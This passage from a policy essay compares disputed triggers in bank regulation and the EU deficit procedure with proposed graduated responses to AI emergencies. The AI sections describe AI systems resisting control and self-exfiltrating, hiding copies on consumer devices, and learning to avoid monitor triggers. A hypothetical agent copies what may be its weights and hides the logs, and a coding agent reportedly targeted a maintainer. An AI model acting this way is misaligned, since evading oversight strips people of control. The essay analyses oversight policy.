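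The bank had disclosed the loss in a note to its accounts, so anyone could have done this subtraction. Depositors eventually did, and they withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and asked for about $100 billion more the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. It went from the top category to closure without passing through the steps between. The Federal Reserve's own review reported that supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times as many as at its peers, but had been slow to make it fix them. GAO had described the same pattern twelve years earlier.

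This barely counts as a dispute over the trigger, since the bank followed the rules and probably bought the bonds for their yield without thinking about prompt corrective action. Yet the industry had helped to shape what counted as capital. In 2019 regulators allowed banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size to exclude from capital their unrealised losses on bonds they might sell, as banks had wanted. In 2023 regulators proposed to reverse this for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but the proposal did not cover bonds held to maturity, where most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses were. Arguments over what counts as capital take place years before any bank is in trouble and affect every bank at once, so they draw far less attention than a fight over one bank's category.

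### Is there a faster signal?

Problems with loans, earnings or managers usually appear before capital falls. GAO tested measures other than capital, including the quality of a bank's assets and how much ready cash it had, and found that they helped to predict failure. They were also better at identifying banks that failed without dropping into the lower capital categories. GAO recommended that regulators consider an additional, earlier trigger, and the regulators generally agreed. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted some change. Raising the required capital ratios was among their top three options, and regulators did raise the Tier 1 minimum from 4% to 6% and add the common equity test. These changes give more warning only of losses that banks record in their accounts.

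Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, proposed a measure that compares a bank's bad loans with its capital, arguing that depositors as well as regulators could follow it. It would probably have reacted sooner than capital did in 2008. But a bank can keep a loan from looking bad by giving the borrower more time or lending it money to pay the interest. The measure also would not have helped with Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's bonds were mostly safe from default.

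Earlier signals generally need more judgment, which gives a bank more to dispute. American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels* reported that the 2011 review gave bankers "some cover" for an argument they were already making. GAO wanted the rules to be tougher and take effect earlier, but a banker could use the same criticism to argue for holding less capital. Regulators can keep both kinds of signal if they attach mild responses to the early, disputable ones and close a bank only when a number leaves little doubt. The present rules come close to this on paper, but they let regulators decide whether to use the early signals at all.

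### The European deficit ladder

Under the legal text reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU's *excessive deficit procedure* applies when a government's annual deficit exceeds 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) or its debt exceeds 60%. The Commission investigates and makes recommendations, but the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, takes the decisions, including whether a deficit is excessive. Any of the governments these ministers represent could be the next to face the procedure.

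| Step | Part of Article 126 of the EU treaty | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Commission reports on a possible breach | Paragraph 3 | Nothing yet |
| Council finds an excessive deficit | Paragraphs 6 and 7 | A limit on spending growth and a deadline |
| Council finds no effective action | Paragraph 8 | A fine of up to 0.02% of GDP for euro countries; possible suspension of some EU funds |
| Council gives formal notice | Paragraph 9 | Detailed demands, for euro countries only |
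| Council finds that the country has ignored the notice | Paragraph 11 | A fine of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months until it acts |

The Council has readily certified the lower steps of the excessive deficit procedure. In 2011, after the financial crisis, 24 of the 27 member states were in the procedure. Problems begin at paragraph 8 of Article 126, where money is at stake.

### France and Germany in 2003

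By 2003 both France and Germany had exceeded the deficit limit of 3% of GDP for two years in a row. The Commission recommended that the Council find their efforts inadequate and give them formal notice, the last step before sanctions. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. In November the recommendations failed to win the required majority. Ministers instead adopted their own text, which put both procedures "in abeyance" in return for promises to cut the deficits.

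Nobody seriously disputed the figures, but the ministers did not make the finding, just as the State Department did not make one after Egypt's coup. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' text because they could not invent their own procedure. But the court accepted that the ministers had no duty to adopt the Commission's recommendation, so they could still stop the procedure by failing to agree.

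In 2005 the Council amended *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), which sets out the steps for dealing with excessive deficits, to give governments longer deadlines and more excuses. Defenders of the change argued, with some justice, that the old rules had required cuts during a slump. A minister who voted against the finding in 2003 could have sincerely thought the response harmful, but the procedure gave him no way to object to it while agreeing that the deficit was excessive.

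### Reversed voting and two fines of zero

After the debt crisis, governments tried to make it harder for the Council to protect its members. A proposal normally needs a qualified majority, which must include states with at least 65% of the population, so a group with a little over 35% can usually block it. From 2011, a fine that the Commission proposed for a euro country would stand unless a qualified majority voted it down within ten days, so opponents now needed at least 65%. In a separate 2012 treaty, euro governments promised to treat the Commission's findings on deficits, which come before any fine, in the same way.

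The first real test came in 2016. Spain and Portugal had run deficits of 5.1% and 4.4% of GDP in 2015, both well above their targets, and in July the Council found that neither had taken effective action. The standard fine at the time was 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. The Commission could propose a smaller fine if a country asked for one and gave reasons. Both countries did, so the Commission proposed no fine, and the Council let that proposal stand.

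Reversed voting made it very hard for the Council to reject a fine, and the pressure moved to the Commission, which decided how large a fine to propose. The new rule then made the Commission's lenient proposal just as hard to overturn as a harsh one, since any minister who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had shown earlier that year how political these judgments could be when he said France had received more leeway "because it is France."

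The 2016 cases count against one version of the severity argument, because the Council made the finding even though a heavy fine was supposed to follow. Unlike the Old Bailey jurors, the ministers and the Commission could make an accurate finding and then cancel the penalty themselves. The Council probably made an accurate finding because everyone expected the penalty to be cancelled.

It is less clear whether the empty threat mattered. Portugal's deficit was below 3% by the end of 2016 and Spain's by 2018. Economic growth explains much of this, but the procedure also kept both governments under scrutiny, and they had reputations to protect.

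### Greece's deficits

A government can also avoid a finding by underreporting its deficit. Greece joined the euro in 2001 on the basis of reported deficits below 3% of GDP. In 2004, a review by the Greek authorities and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showed that the deficit had exceeded 3% every year since 1997. Eurostat then repeatedly refused to vouch for Greek data, but it had little power to inspect the underlying accounts. In October 2009, a new Greek government announced that the deficit for that year would be over 12% of GDP, compared with the 3.7% its predecessor had projected. The final figure was more than 15%.

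The Commission's January 2010 report on Greece's deficit figures blamed deliberate misreporting as well as poor methods. Fear of EU fines is an unlikely motive, because no country had paid one by then. Greece had more to lose from being kept out of the euro and, once it had joined, from lenders demanding higher interest. After the true figures came out, its borrowing costs rose until it needed a €110 billion rescue in May 2010. A trigger can therefore be worth disputing even if the official response is not enforced, because others, such as lenders, also act on the number.

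Andreas Georgiou, who took charge of Greece's statistics in 2010 and corrected the 2009 deficit figure, spent years defending himself against charges that he had inflated it, although Eurostat had accepted his numbers. In 2017 a Greek court gave him a suspended sentence for publishing the data without his board's approval. His prosecution shows that people who produce a measurement may need protection from those who dislike the result.

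The EU gave Eurostat stronger powers of inspection in 2010 and introduced fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for manipulated statistics in 2011. It has imposed these fines on Spain, which paid about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had hidden health spending, and on Austria, which paid about €27 million in 2018 over debts in Salzburg. Both fines were far below the maximum. They also concerned facts about past conduct, so ministers did not have to argue over whether a government's economic policy was reasonable.

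### Bulgaria and the smaller fine

Since 2024 the EU has made its sanctions for government deficits much milder. The maximum fine fell from 0.5% of GDP a year to 0.05% every six months, according to the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure*. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed bringing the separate fine for euro countries into line with this more gradual approach, while keeping the sanctions for manipulated statistics. The proposal would limit the separate fine to 0.02% of GDP, a tenth of what Spain and Portugal had faced. The European Parliament's economics committee backed the proposal in April (European Parliament, 2026).

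A government that falsifies its accounts can face a fine ten times as large as one that honestly reports failing to control its deficit. This is sensible because it makes hiding the deficit less rewarding and more risky.

Bulgaria, which joined the euro in January 2026, became the first test. The Council opened an excessive deficit procedure against it on July 10 (Bonini, 2026, *Bulgaria, il Consiglio UE avvia la procedura per deficit eccessivo*). On November 24 the Commission asked the Council to find that Bulgaria had taken no effective action. EUalive's *Brussels moves to fine Bulgaria over budget blowout months after euro entry* puts the maximum fine at roughly €23 million. Under the old limit it would have been about €230 million. Finance ministers are due to consider the case on December 11.

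Prime Minister Rumen Radev makes the severity argument in The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). He says that many countries had excessive deficits under the old rules, but that because the ceiling on fines was so high "it has never come to actual fining". He called the new fine "symbolic" in financial terms. Radev had reason to blame the procedure, since he was trying to explain away an embarrassment. But his account fits the sequence of events, because the Commission proposed a fine within months of fines becoming ten times smaller.

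Bulgaria's overspending is the obvious alternative explanation for the Commission's recommendation against it. The Commission expects Bulgaria's net expenditure to grow by 10.7% in 2026, against a limit of 4.2%. Even after an allowance for defence, the excess is 2.3% of GDP. The Commission recommended the same finding against Hungary, which cannot receive this fine because it is outside the euro. This suggests that the Commission was responding to the size of the overshoot in both cases, and that the smaller fine at most removed a reason to hold back.

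Radev argued that the finding was unfair because elections had delayed his budget until the summer and other countries were failing to reduce their deficits at all. A finding of no effective action can lead the EU to suspend some of its funding, which would hurt far more than €23 million. Radev was most emphatic about this possibility, insisting that it "will definitely not happen".

His complaint about other countries has some merit. The Commission forecasts 2026 deficits of 5.5% of GDP in France, 5.2% in Belgium and 5.0% in Bulgaria, according to Demokraatti's *Komissio kovistelee Ranskaa Belgiaa velasta ja alijäämistä* (2026). French debt is over 119% of GDP, compared with 33% in Bulgaria. Yet France is among eight countries whose procedures are in abeyance, according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026), and the Commission judged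 France's 2027 budget plan compliant.

Ministers used the same phrase in 2003, but for a different reason. The Council now sets each country a path for its net expenditure, which excludes items such as the extra cost of unemployment in a recession. France can run a larger deficit than Bulgaria and still comply because it is closer to its own path. This is fairer to governments than judging them by a deficit they only partly control. However, much of the argument now takes place earlier, when a country negotiates its path, and outsiders can no longer check compliance by comparing one published figure with 3% of GDP.

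Exceptions add to the difficulty. Federalna's *Evropska komisija upozorila 11 članica EU-a zbog prekoračenja budžetskih pravila* (2026) reports that 19 countries have activated a clause that temporarily loosens the limits, mainly for defence. Bulgaria also benefited from the clause. The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026) notes that Bulgaria put its 2025 deficit at 3.1% of GDP and Eurostat put it at 3.5%, but the defence allowance kept the country within the rules for that year. The head of Bulgaria's Fiscal Council has since said the deficit was understated by about €1.4 billion, and opposition politicians allege that a previous government did this to get into the euro. Nobody has proved the allegation, and national and EU figures often differ because they count spending at different times. Still, the accusation is similar enough to the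 Greek case that Eurostat will have to take it seriously.

### Why regulators close banks but ministers spare governments

Bank regulators are never subject to prompt corrective action themselves, but a finance minister who votes to fine another country may need that country's vote next year. Although reversed voting weakened this exchange of favours, the decision remained political because the Commission needs governments' cooperation for its other work.

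The most severe sanctions in the two systems also harm different people. When American regulators close a bank, they usually sell it to another over a weekend, and insured customers keep their money. The owners lose a stake that is nearly worthless by then. They may still want to keep the bank open and gamble on a recovery, but they have few allies. A fine on a government falls on its taxpayers and makes the deficit slightly larger. Many people who don't excuse overspending still find that absurd, so a country facing a fine can expect sympathy.

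The threat of closure is credible because regulators often close banks, but most of those banks are small. The 157 that failed in 2010 had average assets of about $600 million. GAO notes that during the crisis, regulators used emergency powers to help some of the largest banks because they feared the wider damage if those banks failed. The graduated sanctions for banks therefore differ less from the European ones than their record suggests. In both systems, whoever must certify a breach hesitates when the response would harm many others besides the party that broke the rule. That risk is small in Bulgaria's case, because its economy is a small fraction of the size of France's and a €23 million sanction will not disrupt bond markets.

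A credible threat of severe sanctions gives a bank near the threshold more reason to delay recognising losses. France and Germany could report their deficits accurately in 2003 and rely on other ministers to spare them, while IndyMac had to change its reported capital to avoid sanctions. Independent checks on reported figures are therefore most needed where regulators are willing to impose the sanctions.

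## Graduated responses proposed for AI emergencies

Bank regulators can tie each sanction to a capital ratio. Nobody has a comparable number for how far an AI system has slipped out of its developer's control, so designers of graduated responses to AI emergencies have to rely on signs that are easier to dispute. Some have set out the responses in detail and left the triggers for later, while others have defined the triggers carefully but attached little in the way of a response.

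### Escalation and circuit breakers

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework concentrates on responses to catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses. He divides the responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt, and he treats a system that deliberately resists control differently from one that has failed by accident.

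| Class | Against a system that resists control | After an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0: disruption limited to about one data centre | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches; points at which a person must approve the next step |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting up or shutting down networks; cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; emergency controls on computing power |
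| 2: widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

He proposes deliberate escalation against a hostile system, borrowing the idea of a ladder from Cold War nuclear strategy. Officials at progressively higher levels authorise each step and keep it in force until they verify that the threat is gone. For accidents, he prefers circuit breakers that act automatically at a preset limit and reset quickly, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices collapse. An accident might involve AI agents competing for money or electricity faster than humans can intervene, and it should stop once the connection between them is broken.

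A circuit breaker acts without an official's finding, so nobody can lobby an official to hold back. Companies would still argue beforehand over where to set the limit, as banks do over what counts as capital. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers could be in place soon with fairly little political difficulty. He generally rules them out for Class 2, because a false alarm could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. For Class 2, he wants extremely confident verification and approval from the highest political authority, though he concedes that such confidence may be hard to reach quickly.

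Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, but its two kinds of response require someone to decide whether the system resisted control or merely malfunctioned. That finding could also be disputed, and he acknowledges that he does not explain how responders would make it. A developer would have good reason to call the event an accident, because the response to an accident ends with a quick reset, while the response to an adversary lasts until officials are satisfied that it is safe to stop.

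Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic events may often be easier to detect and verify than lesser ones. This is plausible once a system has begun to damage the power grid, but less so during what he calls the "self-exfiltration window", a brief period when a capable system has escaped but not yet spread. Less drastic measures have the best chance of working during this window, but there is likely to be little evidence to justify them.

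He would ideally set a damage threshold for each class, roughly equal to the damage the response itself would do. Under this rule, a government would not shut down a national network over an incident that had done much less damage than the shutdown would. But damage already done is a lagging measure, like a bank's capital. The case for a shutdown depends on the losses it would still prevent, which could be enormous even when the damage so far is small.

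The steps are also uneven. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump between restricting a single data centre and any wider restriction, because a system that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many. Officials with moderately strong evidence might then have no moderate response available.

Ending the response requires another finding. If officials restore the networks too early, a surviving system can start again. Gruetzemacher describes how a system might hide pieces of itself on consumer devices until news reports showed that the restrictions were easing. Proving that no copy survives would be very difficult. Anthropic's old commitment to pause was similarly hard to end.

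### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues work on the finding that Gruetzemacher leaves out. An assessor using their framework asks, in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military uses, put it out of scope?
3. Does it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or a developer's loss of control?
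4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate" (the incident requires international coordination), "alert" (governments should share information or offer help) and "discard" (no international response is necessary). A yes to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed. This is modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

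Five of the ten incidents led to escalation: a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two led to alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The framework's designers discarded the other three.

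One of these was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. A developer's chat records might have settled the question, so the developer best placed to change the outcome could also have had the most to lose from it. Another was a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The incident failed the first test because the AI had not caused the attack, even though the company may have failed to pass on a credible warning. The last was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, which was out of scope because of legal exclusions for military systems.

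The Grok images and the psychological harm were nearly missed as well. At the peak, users made about 6,700 images an hour, but each image alone might have rated only 2 or 3 for severity. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but no single conversation would have triggered anything. The assessors were able to escalate both incidents by grouping the cases under the fourth criterion. Even then, neither incident met the scale's description of level 4 for any one kind of harm. Both reached level 3 for several kinds, and the scale has no rule for combining them. The assessors' judgment was reasonable, but a company facing a costly response could have disputed it by quoting the scale.

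If some harm is always present, an assessor must either treat the trigger as permanently met or ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise above a baseline, as financial firms do with fraud. This approach needs agreed definitions and shared data, because a developer that sets its own baseline could set it high enough to avoid the trigger.

None of the three outcomes requires a developer to stop anything, and the assessors had no money at stake. The exercise therefore can't show whether people would apply the criteria as fairly if an "escalate" decision could cost a company billions. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see the early signs of an incident first and have the least institutional incentive to report them. They see this as a reason to make reports mandatory.

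### Halts that need more authority the longer they last

A graduated response can also escalate by lasting longer. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the United States government might run a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether the government should do so.

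In her plan, any member of the technical staff, however junior, can halt a training run if they suspect an extreme and imminent risk. They need only tell a designated colleague, who stops the run. That colleague stays away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt must then justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams, perhaps within the hour. If those teams find the concern credible, they pass it within several more hours to the project's board and a senior government official. The board makes the final decision to resume the run or extend the pause. The president can also order an immediate halt.

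Toyota lets anyone on its production lines pull a cord that stops the line if they suspect a problem with safety or quality. The same approach suits an ambiguous AI trigger, because a brief halt requires only a suspicion and does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. It also gives the project time to gather the stronger evidence needed to justify a longer pause.

Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that an employee could use this power for sabotage. A more cautious version would let staff request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would have to consider quickly. She prefers letting everyone pause immediately if the project wants to take the least risk, because nobody has ruled out an AI system improving itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. Requiring senior approval after the first hour limits the harm a saboteur could do.

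One recommendation is that technical teams present the board with a *safety case* before training resumes. This is a structured argument from evidence that continuing would not pose intolerable risks. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the rule applied to every halt, an engineer's one-hour stop could turn into a pause of unknown length, and managers would have a strong reason to discourage staff from halting training. The plan would work better if short halts expired unless someone senior renewed them, and safety cases were required only for longer pauses and planned checkpoints.

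A single national project would have no domestic competitors to overtake it during a pause, so it would have one less reason to dispute a trigger. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such a project might still tolerate some risk of catastrophe for fear of falling behind other countries.

### Anthropic's regulatory ladder

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of government policies that become stricter as risk increases. Its safety roadmap set a deadline of July 1. The ladder would start with transparency and basic oversight for current models, then add more rigorous outside testing and deeper government oversight as capabilities grew. Regulation at the top might resemble that of nuclear energy or finance.

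Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June and recorded on July 8 that this fulfilled the goal. Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator. It also lists remedies lawmakers could choose from: fines, bans on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation and, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already on the market.

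These remedies rise in severity, but the framework does not tie stricter duties to higher levels of capability, although the word "ladder" suggested that it would. It proposes much the same duties for every developer above a certain size and says lawmakers could start with a lighter approach and revisit it later. This may be prudent, given how ambiguous Anthropic had found its own capability thresholds, but it leaves a future legislature to decide what would trigger stricter duties.

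The framework lists four violations that could lead to a remedy. Three concern procedure: the developer has not published the required documents, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. A regulator could establish most of these without much argument. The fourth is that the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation has found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

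The fourth violation could lead to a ban, which would restore the pressure that Anthropic had tried to remove from its own policy, because staff would again have a reason to soften a grave assessment. The independent evaluator is the main protection against this. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that developers can't choose a lenient one.

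Anthropic also lists ways to limit the regulator's power. The regulator might have to ask a court to impose each remedy, or it might be allowed to act only on the four listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. In an imminent emergency, it could impose a provisional remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A provisional ban would harm the developer less than an open-ended one and give it a date for its hearing. But the ban could lapse just because the court had not yet ruled, so the developer would gain from delay.

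In October, a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked to Politico. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A regulator can measure a capital ratio but not harm that hasn't happened, so officials would have to forecast the harm, and the developer could produce a lower forecast.

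In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing federal bill, and arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under existing law. He saw the draft as a victory for Anthropic's business interests. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill.

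Anthropic's plans have since moved towards controlling the pace of AI development. In its roadmap, the company now promises that by January 15, 2027 it will either make a proposal on that pace or explain why it has decided against one. In November Amodei included "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves among his principles for legislation. A speed limit could be a useful intermediate response, since a developer that has to slow down loses less than one that has to stop and so has less reason to deny that the trigger was met.

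### Sabotage between rival states

The proposals so far assume that a government or a company can order the response. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in a 2025 paper that no superpower would let a rival gain an insurmountable lead through superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in almost every cognitive task. The threatened superpower would first threaten to sabotage the rival's project. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

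Possible attacks escalate from covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that states communicate their escalation ladders clearly, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. A country that knows how its rival will escalate can stop before the next attack, and a rival with covert options does not have to start with physical strikes.

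Critics have focused on the trigger. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, objects that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a similar point about what a rival can reliably see. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that states might struggle to tell who had sabotaged a project, and contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. The Soviet Union could tell whether a missile had landed, but a government watching a foreign data centre may not know whether its computers are training a superintelligence or running a chatbot.

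Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to the critics by defending deterrence with stabilising measures. If states would threaten sabotage anyway, as the original paper argued, a published escalation ladder should at least be safer than an improvised one. But publishing the ladder does not show whether the trigger has been met. The country that feels threatened certifies that the line has been crossed, and the accused country can always deny it.

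The milder responses could also become unavailable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on states being able to interfere with each other's projects, but governments also want to protect those projects from theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, with a risk of nuclear war. A government with no milder option has a strong reason to decide that its rival has not crossed the threshold. It might also strike on weak evidence if it thought it would lose everything by being wrong about the danger.

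### An illustrative ladder

In a hypothetical case, a company's monitoring software finds that an AI agent working on training code has copied several large encrypted files to a server it had no reason to use. Forty minutes of logs are missing. The agent may have tried to copy its own weights and hide the attempt, or it may have made an ordinary backup while the logging system was broken.

| Rung | Trigger | Response | Duration | Cost to the company |
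|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unexplained copying and missing logs | Preserve all records and admit outside inspectors | Inspectors report within 24 hours | $2 million |
| 2 | Inspectors cannot rule out that the agent was evading control | Stop training and using the model | 72 hours, then expires | $90 million |
| 3 | Fresh evidence, such as proof that the files contain weights | Longer pause, ordered by an independent panel | 60 days, renewable only on further evidence | $2 billion |

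At the first level of response, the company's lawyers may object that the preserved records will turn up in later lawsuits, and its security staff may not want outsiders near the model weights. Both would be inclined to call the copying a routine backup. Protection for trade secrets and a rule that admitting inspectors concedes nothing would address much of their concern.

Customers whose own products depend on the model would also dispute the 72-hour halt. They could fairly say that "cannot rule out" is a low standard, but a low standard suits a halt this short, as it suited Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Some safety advocates would object that three days is too little time to investigate. The company would gain little by going to court over the halt alone, because the halt would probably end before the hearing.

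The long pause would cause the fiercest dispute. If the inspectors gave the agent a similar task in a controlled test and it hid its copying again, the company's experts might argue that the test was artificial, and they might be right. Investors would pay for more experts, competitors would argue that the danger was real, and government departments that use the model might quietly support the company. Panel members would have no money at stake, but they could still hesitate, as the Old Bailey jurors did, because a pause would harm others.

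Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the company can spend $50 million to lower the chance of any one finding by 30 percentage points. Considered separately, disputing the inspection would save an expected $0.6 million, the halt $27 million and the long pause $600 million, so only the long pause is worth disputing. But the halt also becomes worth disputing if it raises the chance of the long pause by about 4 percentage points, because the expected saving is then 0.3 × ($90 million + 0.04 × $2 billion), or $51 million.

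The requirement for fresh evidence is meant to keep that link weak. It does little to reassure a company that suspects its agent did copy the weights, so determined resistance to an undemanding first step may be a warning sign. It would be a weak sign, because companies also have honest reasons to keep outsiders out.

### Failures too fast or too slow for the ladder

Graduated responses take time, and an AI emergency may develop faster than the steps can be carried out. In the example, the inspectors have 24 hours, which would be far too long if the agent needed only one hour to spread. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Better communication can only partly solve this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American system for urgent intelligence warnings that, in its first year, cut the time they took to reach the White House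 from nine and a half hours to less than one. That delay would be acceptable in a diplomatic crisis but too long for a failure that unfolds in minutes.

The usual reply is to make the first halt automatic. The monitoring software could suspend the agent for an hour as soon as its logs went missing, before anyone had decided what the gap meant. At the example's rate of $90 million for 72 hours, stopping the whole model for an hour would cost about $1.25 million. Twenty false alarms a year would cost $25 million, much less than a single 72-hour halt. But a halt can't recover weights that have already been exfiltrated, and a capable system might learn which signs trigger the software and avoid them.

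Rules can also let officials skip steps, as Gomez and colleagues do with their third criterion, which sends a theft of weights straight to escalation. In the example, clear proof that the weights had left the company should lead directly to the panel, without a 72-hour halt first. But if officials can skip steps simply because they feel the matter is urgent, the company will treat the first inspection as a possible route to a 60-day pause and fight it accordingly. Officials should be able to skip to a higher step only when the evidence meets that step's standard.

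Graduated responses are harder to apply to slow failures. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over several years and lose the skills and institutions they would need to take back control. There would be no single event to certify, and a faster halt would not help. Regular measurement against a baseline, which Gomez and colleagues propose for psychological harm, seems more promising, though they warn that nobody yet has enough data to set reliable baselines.

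### Low rungs as a substitute for action

A government under pressure may order an inspection because it looks like action and provokes little opposition. An AI regulator could keep inspecting a dangerous model while putting off stronger measures, much as American bank regulators have done with watch lists and the EPA with notices of intent to list.

A deadline for each decision would make this harder. When the 72 hours run out, the panel might have to publish a finding on whether the evidence for a longer pause exists. If the panel fails to decide and the halt expires, delay favours the company, as silence after the coup in Egypt favoured those who wanted aid to continue. If the halt continues instead, delay favours the regulator, and the company has reason to treat even a three-day halt as the start of a long pause.

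Letting a short halt expire seems better, because companies will tolerate it more readily and staff will be less afraid to call one. However, inspectors who are close to an answer after three days would have to let the model restart. Allowing someone more senior to approve a single extension of a few days would ease the problem without making the halt open-ended, but it would probably not be enough for questions as unclear as those Anthropic faced over biological weapons.

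### Fighting the first rung to avoid the last

Requiring separate evidence for each level of response gives companies less reason to dispute the first one, and rule-makers can also make it less risky to be honest early. Gomez and colleagues point to the aviation rule that requires investigation of near misses without assigning blame. A developer with similar protection could report the missing logs without admitting carelessness, though it would still fear a pause if the investigation went badly.

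Compensation for false alarms would help more with the halt itself. Suppose the government promised to repay the full $90 million if inspectors later found that the agent had made an ordinary backup. A company that was 90% sure of its innocence would then expect to lose only $9 million, while one that was 20% sure would still expect to lose $72 million. The promise would therefore most reassure companies with little to hide, which a false alarm would otherwise discourage from cooperating.

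Compensation for false alarms should not come from the regulator's budget, because that would give the regulator a financial reason not to order halts. A fund paid for by all large developers would avoid this. The harder problem is that a finding of "false alarm" would be worth $90 million to the company, giving it a strong reason to argue for one. For a 60-day pause, the same finding would be worth $2 billion, which is a good reason to limit compensation to short halts. In many cases nobody will ever know what the agent was doing, so the rules would have to specify in advance who bears the cost in those cases.
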